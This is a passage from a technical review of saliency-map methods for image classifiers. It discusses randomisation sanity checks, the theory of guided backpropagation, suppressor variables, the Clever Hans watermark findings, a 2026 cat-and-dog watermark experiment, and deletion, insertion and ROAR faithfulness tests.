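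Adebayo and colleagues passed gradient maps and Grad-CAM because their maps changed as learned weights were replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed. However, Grad-CAM scored about as high on SSIM as the two methods that failed, so its pass did not come from that measure.

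Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still recognisable after several steps of randomising the model's layers. But the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs. The rank correlation between the signed scores and the original ones fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the correlation between absolute values still reflected the visible likeness.

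A picture with four white pixels on a black background shows how both can be true. Suppose the trained network gives the white pixels scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the random network gives them +1, −1, +1 and −1, and both give every black pixel 0. The correlation between the two maps is 0. Without the signs, which many heatmaps leave out, the maps are identical.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in 2018 that the method passes the randomization test if one keeps the signs of the attributions. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) endorse this point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. It seems a fair defence of the attribution values, but it doesn't much help someone looking at an unsigned heatmap, who would see a bird whether or not the model's weights had been randomized.

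The shuffled-label test gave similar results. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps also kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

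### Where the surviving picture comes from

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in an image's brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with saliency maps from Inception v3, and the guided backpropagation maps looked strikingly similar. When they blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as before.

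The resemblance proves little by itself. A network may well rely on outlines, and then a correct map would look like an edge detector's output too. More telling is what they worked out for a very small network, which slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q \,\in\, \{-1,\,0,\,1\}} w_{pq}\; a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

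where $p$ and $q$ run over the filter's nine weights, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit region the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Along an edge some are on and some are off, and the gradient changes. This happens even if the filter is random. Some of the outlines in a map therefore come from the architecture, and that goes for plain gradients as well.

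For guided backpropagation there is a stronger result. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a random network with one wide convolutional layer, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class one asks about. The plain gradient of the same network is noise. To see why, take a small patch $y$ of the image. Up to scale, the patch's contribution to the map is

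$$\sum_i h(V_i)\; w^{(i)}\; \mathbf{1}\big[w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0\big]$$

where $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th filter and $V_i$ is the weight that connects its response to the class score. For the plain gradient, $h(V) = V$. Positive and negative weights are equally common in a random network, so the terms cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative ones, with $h(V) = \max(0, V)$, and what remains is a sum of filters that responded to the patch. A random filter that responds to a patch resembles it slightly, and its other features average out over many filters, so the sum looks like the patch. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for a close match.

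The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to trained networks. But Nie and colleagues also used VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, to make maps of a photograph of a tabby cat for several randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps changed greatly from class to class, while the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

Other methods that modify the backward pass can lose information from the later layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019), by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, describes this as convergence. For example, a relevance rule might count only positive contributions in a network with two units per layer, where each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the split is 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. If it starts on the second unit, the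 numbers are reversed. So if one unit stands for "cat" and the other for "dog", the two classes soon get nearly the same map. Methods that use the true gradient, or that only run the model on altered images, do not have this problem.

Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still resemble the image for a simpler reason. Both methods multiply by the input, which is also why the black camera received no credit. On MNIST, where the background is black, this multiplication gives the map the shape of the digit whatever the network computes. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the image still dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also attribute the similarity between maps to this multiplication, and add that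 the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

If this account is right, guided backpropagation should pass on a network without ReLUs, because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) happened to test such a case in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. EfficientDet-D0, a network that finds and labels objects in a photograph, has no ReLUs, and its guided backpropagation maps turned into noise when its weights were random. On an older detector, Faster R-CNN, the maps kept a checkerboard pattern and changed much less. The researchers rated the changes by eye on 15 detections, and EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 while Faster R-CNN scored 1. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the model than on the saliency method.

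### The trouble with a lone object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method may fail this test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may well respond mostly to the digit too. If so, the correct map is roughly the same for both networks, and a method that produces the correct map for each will fail the test. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, which could have a similar effect.

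The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps. A comparison on one task therefore can't isolate the effect of the model. Yona and Greenfeld address this by adding tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should give different maps.

In the simplest of these tasks, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete. Guided backpropagation maps for this network were clearly different from those for a network with random weights, even on ordinary complete digits. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network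 and the digit for the second.

Another experiment combined two photographs into one picture, one from a group of five classes (such as espresso) and one from another group (such as baboon). The correct label was always the class from the first group. A ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet reached about 77% accuracy after further training. For this network, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, and for the ResNet-18 before the extra training, it highlighted both halves of the picture.

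This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation ignores what a network has learned. On ordinary photographs, however, a viewer still can't tell from the map whether the network had any training. The experiments also compare different networks rather than different classes within one network, so they don't affect the result about the tabby cat. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, correctly it seems, that a method's failure on a particular task does not show that the method is insensitive to weights in general.

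Yona and Greenfeld concentrate on random weights, but their objection also applies to shuffled labels. A network that has memorised its training digits still has to use the strokes to tell one image from another, because the picture contains nothing else, so a map that highlights the strokes could be correct.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the test on the new tasks, so passing it is no reason to prefer one to the other. The researchers suspect that the test may be too weak to separate most methods.

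### Noise passes too

Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does badly in tests that randomise the model's weights. But when the team blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the class probability fell, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Several members of the team had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their explanation for the contradiction is mathematical and anyone can check it.

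Part of the explanation is the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two unrelated patterns of noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero too, which is the best possible result. A method that ignored the network completely and returned fresh noise every time would come out on top. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise. When a gradient map changes a lot, the test can't separate how much of the change comes from the weights and how much from the noise.

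The order of randomisation matters as well. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged, and if those layers don't respond to grass, no set of weights above them can make grass affect the output. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove that if the signals in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of signals, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted unit above. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, and a method whose map changes completely may be the worse one.

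They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test instead in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the noise that had helped the gradient methods. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

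Their other version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more disorderly the map becomes once all the weights are random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. But entropy depends only on how often each score occurs, not where. If randomizing the network moved the bright patch from the dog to the ball and the map kept the same set of scores, $q$ would be zero.

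Neither version settles which method is best. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, every method tested, including guided backpropagation, passed the yes-or-no test because its maps changed at least somewhat when the weights were random. A purely random map, which should have come last, sometimes ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaved, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the new versions scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.74.

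A map can pass a randomisation test without being correct, because passing only shows that the map varies with the weights in some way. Noise passes, and a map that depends on the weights can still highlight a watermark that was useless in training, as in the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier. Failing is more informative about a particular map. If the map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it isn't evidence of what the training added, even if it happens to be correct.

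In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still gave guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails such checks because of its modified backward rule. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favorably, as displays of the image information the network used, which people mistake for importance scores. This would explain why the maps resemble the photograph, but it would also mean that a pixel's brightness doesn't measure how much the pixel mattered, which is what most people want a saliency map to show.

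### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has the same problem, and gives as one example the plausible-looking saliency maps produced from networks with random weights.

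Its proposal turns the randomisation test into a statistical one. Researchers choose a number $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, compute it for the trained network, and then compute it again for $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the count covers the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. Full randomisation is only one option. Randomising a single block, shuffling the labels or using a half-trained network each answers a different question about where the result comes from.

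This test is stricter than the 2018 one because the map has to be better for the trained network than for the random ones, not just different. The paper's own experiments used language models. Simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT more accurately than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. The paper still calls passing such a test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of the same network may all pass.

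For saliency maps, the result depends heavily on the choice of $T$. One suggestion in the paper is the correlation between a map's scores and the effects of actually changing the input. In the boat classifier from the first section, each region's contribution equals the drop in the boat score when that region turns black, even if random numbers replace the weights 3, 2 and 10. The correlation is therefore 1 for the trained model and for every random one, so the p-value is also 1, and a perfectly accurate map would not count as a discovery. The comparison with the salmon fails here because a dead fish isn't judging anyone's emotions, while a random network does compute something, and a good map describes it correctly.

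The test makes more sense when $T$ measures the quantity that the claim is about. For the chest X-rays with the hospital tag, $T$ could be the share of the map's total score that falls on the tag. If that share is just as large for random networks, the bright tag in the trained network's map is not evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

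## Is a highlighted feature informative or only conspicuous?

The best-known success claimed for saliency maps is the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear model to a statistical summary of small image patches. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

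### How the watermark came to light

In the LRP maps, the brightest pixels for the network lay on the horse and rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier lay on a small copyright watermark in the lower left corner. The researchers found similar watermarks in about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures. When they removed the watermark from some images, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They called this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

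As with the hospital tag on the chest X-rays, the map only showed where to look. Searching the data showed that the watermark predicted the label, and editing the pictures showed that the classifier depended on it. Still, maps are worth looking at, because people had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks. The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats even received negative scores where they hid the water, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

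Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. Their method, SpRAy, shrinks the maps to a common size and clusters similar ones. For horses it found four groups: horse and rider, the hurdles of show jumping, and the watermark in upright and in wide pictures. It also revealed that the neural network had learned to use the filled margins of aeroplane pictures as a shortcut. The network needed square inputs, so the software had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels, and in aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue. Changing how the software filled the margins had a strong effect on the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through the maps for all 20 classes themselves.

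A saliency map can highlight a feature that carries no information about the label, although the horse story might suggest otherwise. This can happen because the feature helps the model in some other way, or because the map highlights whatever is conspicuous.

### A feature that helps without informing

Suppose a model has to tell from a photograph whether a lamp is on. One patch of the picture shows the lamp. Its brightness is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is 1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off, and $d$ is the daylight in the room, measured from its average. Another patch shows a bare wall that the lamp doesn't reach, so its brightness is $x_2 = d$. The daylight has nothing to do with the lamp. The best linear model subtracts the wall from the lamp:

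$$f(x) = 1 \cdot x_1 - 1 \cdot x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

This model is always right. If the daylight follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, a model that uses only the lamp patch is right 63% of the time. A model that uses only the wall does no better than chance. The wall is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in the lamp patch.

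On a bright day with the lamp on, $s = 1$ and $d = 3$. The lamp patch has brightness 4 and the wall patch has brightness 3, so against a baseline of zero they contribute 4 and −3 to the score. A heatmap without signs would show the wall as three quarters as important as the lamp. On a dark day with $d = -3$, the contributions are −2 and 3, so all the support for "on" comes from the wall patch, and the lamp patch counts against it. The weights can be just as misleading. If the wall catches only half as much daylight, the model has to double the wall patch's brightness before subtracting, which gives the uninformative wall patch twice the weight of the informative lamp patch.

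Researchers in psychological measurement were already writing about suppressors in the 1970s. The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers train linear models on recordings and would like to read the weights as a map of the brain. A surgeon who has to decide where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a large weight may only mark a place where the model measures noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed converting the weights into an activation pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

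$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

If the lamp is on half the time, this is 1 for the lamp patch. It is 0 for the wall, because the output depends only on whether the lamp is on, which is unrelated to the wall's brightness.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, carried the idea over to deep networks. They divide an input into a signal, the part that varies with the desired output, and a distractor, the part that says nothing about it. On the bright day the two patches split up as follows, before and after multiplication by the weights:

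$$\underbrace{(4,\,3)}_{\text{brightness}} = \underbrace{(1,\,0)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{(3,\,3)}_{\text{distractor}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{(4,\,-3)}_{\text{contributions}} = (1,\,0) + (3,\,-3)$$

The map shows each patch separately, so the distractor's contributions of 3 and −3 both appear in it, even though they cancel in the model's output. In a linear model, gradients and guided backpropagation return the weights, and basic LRP returns the weights times the input, so none of them recovers the signal. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a method for deep networks should at least get the linear case right. Their method, PatternAttribution, uses training images to estimate which direction carries the signal for each unit, and uses that direction in the backward pass.

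Kindermans and colleagues tested whether trained networks have many distractors to deal with, using VGG-16 and ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they removed the estimated signal from its input and measured how well the remainder still predicted the unit's output. The better the estimate, the less well the remainder should predict it. Taking the weights as the signal's direction worked to some extent in the first layer, but in the higher layers it was not much better than taking a random direction. Directions learned from data did clearly better. This suggests that the weights in a real network do much of their work by cancelling distractors, though the test covered single units and not whole saliency maps.

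### What a highlight would have to mean

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) turned the rule from the horse story into a formal requirement on saliency methods. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call it the statistical association property. If a method gives feature $x_j$ a score $e_j$ that is reliably different from zero, then $x_j$ must be statistically associated with the label $y$:

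$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which methods have the property in a more general version of the lamp problem, where the noise in the two features is only partly shared. Most of the popular ones do not. For the lamp on the bright day, the scores are:

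| Method | Lamp patch | Wall patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, or Shapley values with an absent patch set to its average | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley values with an absent patch left unknown | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME also credits the wall, since it fits a linear model to one that is already linear. So does the version of the Shapley value that leaves an absent patch unknown, even though it accounts for how the features vary together in the data. Someone who sees only a lamp patch of brightness 4 can't tell a lit lamp from strong daylight, and the model's expected output is 0.42. Seeing the wall as well raises it to 1, so the wall gets credit for half of the difference.

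In Wilming and colleagues' analysis, the methods that assign no importance to the suppressor all use statistics of the training data. A map computed only from the model and the picture can't do the same, because whether a highlighted patch is informative depends on data that the calculation doesn't use. For example, the model $x_1 - x_2$ could also solve another task, such as judging which of two lamps is brighter when their brightness varies independently. In that task $x_2$ is informative, but the model is the same, and if the pixel values are too, the map will be identical.

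A model may use a highlighted feature only to correct for the effect of something else, which makes some popular uses of saliency maps unreliable. A doctor might dismiss such a model because the highlighted region has no known link to the disease. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. Scientists looking for new risk factors in such a model could wrongly conclude that age is one.

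### But the model does use the wall

One reply is that a saliency map is supposed to describe the model, and the model does use the wall. Replacing the wall patch with a constant lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 63%, and a map that left the wall blank would hide this. On this view, the score of −3 is correct, and the viewer is wrong to take "used by the model" to mean "informative about the lamp".

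If two photographs differ only in the wall patch, the model gives them different scores. When one is the baseline for the other, Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom therefore requires a method to give the wall credit, but the statistical association property forbids it. No method can satisfy both on this model, so anyone designing one has to decide whether the map should describe the function the model computes or the information in the data. Kindermans and colleagues treat these as separate and complementary kinds of explanation, because the gradient shows how a model extracts the signal but not what the signal is.

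Haufe and colleagues concede much of this. They say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to drop superfluous inputs may need that. But they dispute that "using a feature" is a clear idea. If the daylight in the room changes, both patches change together and the model's output stays the same, but if someone repaints only the wall patch in the photograph, the output changes. The model is unaffected by daylight because it is sensitive to the wall patch, which measures the daylight.

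Whether a highlighted feature is informative matters when someone acts on the map. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to the applicant's sex. It may be using a link between sex and past hiring decisions, or it may be correcting another feature, such as a test score, for the influence of sex. The map highlights sex in both cases. A developer who deleted the feature would fix the model in the first case but make it less fair in the second.

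The statistical association property has a weakness, because it applies to features one at a time. For example, an image might contain two patches, each black or white at random, with a label that indicates whether their colours match. Neither patch alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. Under the property, a method could not credit either patch, even though nothing else in the image is informative. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only single features and leave interactions to future work. The property is too strict as a definition of importance. It is better understood as the condition under which it would be safe to infer that a highlighted feature is informative even on its own.

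None of this shows how often suppressors distort maps of real photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* states that the practical effect is hard to estimate and likely to vary considerably between fields. In photographs, the likely suppressors are lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the thing to be recognised. A translucent watermark is one such object and can also be a shortcut, so it suits an experiment that compares the two roles.

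### Cats, dogs and a watermark

*Feature salience*, published in February 2026, reports an experiment on why a watermark might receive high scores. Its authors set out four possible explanations in advance: the watermark is informative, the model uses it as a suppressor, it is new to the model, or it simply stands out. Three of the four authors had worked on the suppressor papers, but the results did not favor the explanation they had long argued for.

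The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a pale, translucent watermark made up of a logo and some text, so the watermark predicted the label. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats carried it, so it gave no information about the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points.

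The networks trained with the class-dependent watermark learned to use it as a shortcut. The study measures performance by the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat picture, so guessing gives 0.5. These networks scored 0.92 on pictures watermarked the same way, but 0.79 on pictures where cats and dogs carried the watermark equally often. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on every kind of test picture. A useful map should show this difference, since only the first group would perform worse if the watermark stopped predicting the label.

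The researchers then took every test picture with and without the watermark and computed maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, the backward pass of Zeiler and Fergus that lets only positive signals through. They dropped the signs, averaged over the three colours, and compared the mean score $a$ of the $D_w$ pixels in the watermark's area $W$ with the mean over all $D$ pixels:

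$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} a_i}$$

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels scored twice as high as the average pixel. For the cat pictures, two of the methods gave these values:

| Watermark in training | Integrated Gradients, with / without watermark in the test picture | LRP ($\alpha\beta$ version), with / without |
|---|---|---|
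| Mostly on dogs | 1.89 / 1.11 | 2.11 / 1.01 |
| Equally on both | 1.72 / 1.03 | 1.77 / 0.99 |
| Never | 2.44 / 1.17 | 3.18 / 1.13 |

The maps highlighted the watermark regardless of its role in training. Across the five methods, its presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, while whether it had been class-dependent or balanced in training explained 2% to 3%. Even an edge detector gave a relative importance of 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so for a network that had learned the shortcut, its absence was evidence for "cat". Yet the maps scored the empty spot about the same as the rest of the picture. The results were similar when the researchers put the watermark in random places.

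The figure of 2% to 3% probably makes the maps look a little worse than they are, because the analysis pooled pictures with and without the watermark, and the training had little to affect in the pictures without it. A fairer comparison is how much the watermark raised the relative importance of its area. For Integrated Gradients, the rise was 0.78 after class-dependent training and 0.69 after balanced training. For the LRP version in the table, it was 1.10 and 0.79. So the maps contain some trace of the shortcut, but someone with only one network and one map has nothing to compare it with, and could hardly tell a relative importance of 1.89 from one of 1.72 by looking.

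Watermarks received the highest scores in networks trained without them. The difference between these networks and the other two groups explained between 3% and 33% of the variation in scores, depending on the method. Given these numbers, the researchers overstate their case when they write that what a model has learned appears to play a negligible role in these maps. Later in the paper, they allow that novelty and informativeness may both contribute. Suppression is a poor explanation because it predicts higher scores after balanced training than after training without watermarks, and the results showed the opposite.

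### When white becomes zero

A further experiment showed that some of the maps reflected little about the networks. Image software normally stores black as 0 and white as 1. The researchers reversed this and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks performed about as well as before and relied on the shortcut just as much. But for the SHAP approximation and one version of LRP, the watermark's area now scored lower with the watermark than without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for both groups of networks that had seen watermarks in training, including those for which the watermark was a real shortcut.

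The baseline is probably the reason. All three of these methods measure from zero or multiply by the pixel's value, and after the reversal a pale watermark is close to zero, so it loses its credit just as the black camera does against a black baseline. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, and it still gave the watermark a higher score, as did the other version of LRP. For Integrated Gradients, the two results don't contradict each other, because changing the baseline from black to white changes what the method measures. But the shortcut was there in both cases, and whether the map highlighted it depended on a convention for storing colours.

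The study's other main experiment used brightness in place of a watermark. The researchers took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-dependent version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The shortcut was even stronger here, with the AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer matched the class. Darkness indicated "animal" as strongly as brightness indicated "vehicle", so a map of the informative features should give lightness a similar share of the importance in dark and bright pictures. Four of the five methods gave it a larger share in bright pictures and a smaller one in dark pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained.

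Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness a larger share in both darkened and brightened pictures when brightness had been class-dependent in training, and showed no such difference otherwise. This is the desired behaviour, even though deconvolution is closely related to guided backpropagation, whose maps had looked much the same for trained and random networks. The result shows that not every method's saliency maps follow brightness. But the effect was small, and deconvolution did no better than the other methods with the watermark, so there is little reason to recommend it.

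### What the watermark did to the networks

The strongest objection to *Feature salience* is that a useless watermark may still have influenced the networks. Networks trained without watermarks had never learned to ignore them, and their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one. If the watermark changed their outputs, a map of what affected the output should highlight it. The results are therefore strong evidence against reading "highlighted" as "informative", but weaker evidence against reading it as "influential". Testing the second reading would require adding the watermark to each picture, measuring how much the class score changed, and comparing that change with the map.

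The balanced networks are harder for a defender of saliency maps to explain, because their AUROC was almost the same with and without watermarks. They may have learned to subtract the watermark. Its pixels would then make large positive and negative contributions that cancel, like those of the lamp and the wall, and a map of absolute values would be bright even though the total effect was close to zero. A signed map might have shown the cancellation. The researchers dropped the signs to measure importance in general rather than for one class, and many published heatmaps also omit them. But as with the junco in the randomisation tests, we can't tell from the study how a signed map would have performed.

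The study has other limits. The researchers tested only networks with three convolutional layers and no pretraining on a large dataset, and they tested no vision transformers. They also left out Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME. All settings were the software's defaults. The researchers defend this choice by saying that Lapuschkin and colleagues used similar settings, and that tuning a method requires pictures for which the right answer is already known, which users seldom have. They also didn't control how informative the animals were, so the cat or dog may sometimes have scored higher than the watermark. No other group seems to have published a reply or a replication.

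The horse pictures offer some evidence that the maps show more than what is conspicuous. The neural network's map did not highlight the watermark, even though it should have if conspicuousness alone decided what was highlighted, and removing the watermark made no difference to the network. The two maps of the same photograph therefore differed in the way the two classifiers did, although the comparison isn't clean because the Fisher vector classifier needed different LRP rules. The filling around the aeroplanes is stronger evidence. A plain blue margin has no sharp edges and hardly stands out, yet the maps led the researchers to it, and the network turned out to depend on it. They could be sure of that dependence only after they had changed the margins and run the network again.

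## Does removing the highlighted region change the output?

Researchers now routinely score saliency maps by changing the picture and running the classifier again, the same step that confirmed the watermark. If the highlighted pixels mattered, removing them should change the output more than removing other pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion starts with the whole picture and removes pixels in the order of their scores, highest first, usually by painting them black or grey. After each step the experimenter runs the model again and notes the probability of the original class. With a good map, the probability should fall early. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and puts the pixels back in the same order, so the probability should rise early. Both tests come from the 2018 paper that introduced RISE. The area under the curve turns each test into a single number:

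$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $n$ steps. Low values are good for deletion and high values for insertion.

The boat classifier from the first section is a small example. Suppose water, hull and mast each cover a third of the picture, and we remove a region by turning it black. Before any region is removed, the model gives a boat probability of 0.67.

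| Order of the regions | Boat probability as they turn black | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mast, water, hull (gradient) | 0.67, 0.55, 0.55, 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Water, hull, mast (contribution to the boat score) | 0.67, 0.67, 0.43, 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Hull, mast, water (contribution to the lead over "lake") | 0.67, 0.43, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The third map does best on both tests. But if the experimenter tracks the raw boat score as a share of its starting value, the deletion areas become 0.54, 0.31 and 0.65, and the third map comes last. The experimenter defines what the test measures by choosing which output to track and what to paint over the pixels, and those choices affect which map does best.

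Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 20 tree species from smartphone photographs of bark. The photographs came from only four districts of Bangladesh, so the network might have learned to recognise the places instead of the bark. Its Grad-CAM maps mostly covered the trunk. On 200 test pictures, the maps did better than a random map on both deletion (0.298 against 0.342, where lower is better) and insertion (0.476 against 0.354, where higher is better).

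Ali and colleagues call this separation modest and attribute it to the evidence in bark being distributed over the whole trunk. The deletion scores had a spread of 0.154, more than three times the gap, so the average advantage is weak evidence about any single map. A random map is also a weak baseline because it usually scatters holes over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM removes a compact area. Perhaps any compact area on the trunk would have done as well.

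Other studies combine the numbers differently. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which tests maps for vision transformers, also subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and calls the difference faithfulness.

### When the mask does the damage

As Sundararajan and colleagues warned, the probability may fall only because the model never trained on pictures with holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50, a convolutional network, labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures with such holes still reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because it had not trained on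 pictures like them.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove and retrain (ROAR). They compute a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the result. The lower its accuracy on the altered test pictures, the better the map found the useful pixels. They did this for 18 kinds of map on three sets of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each combination.

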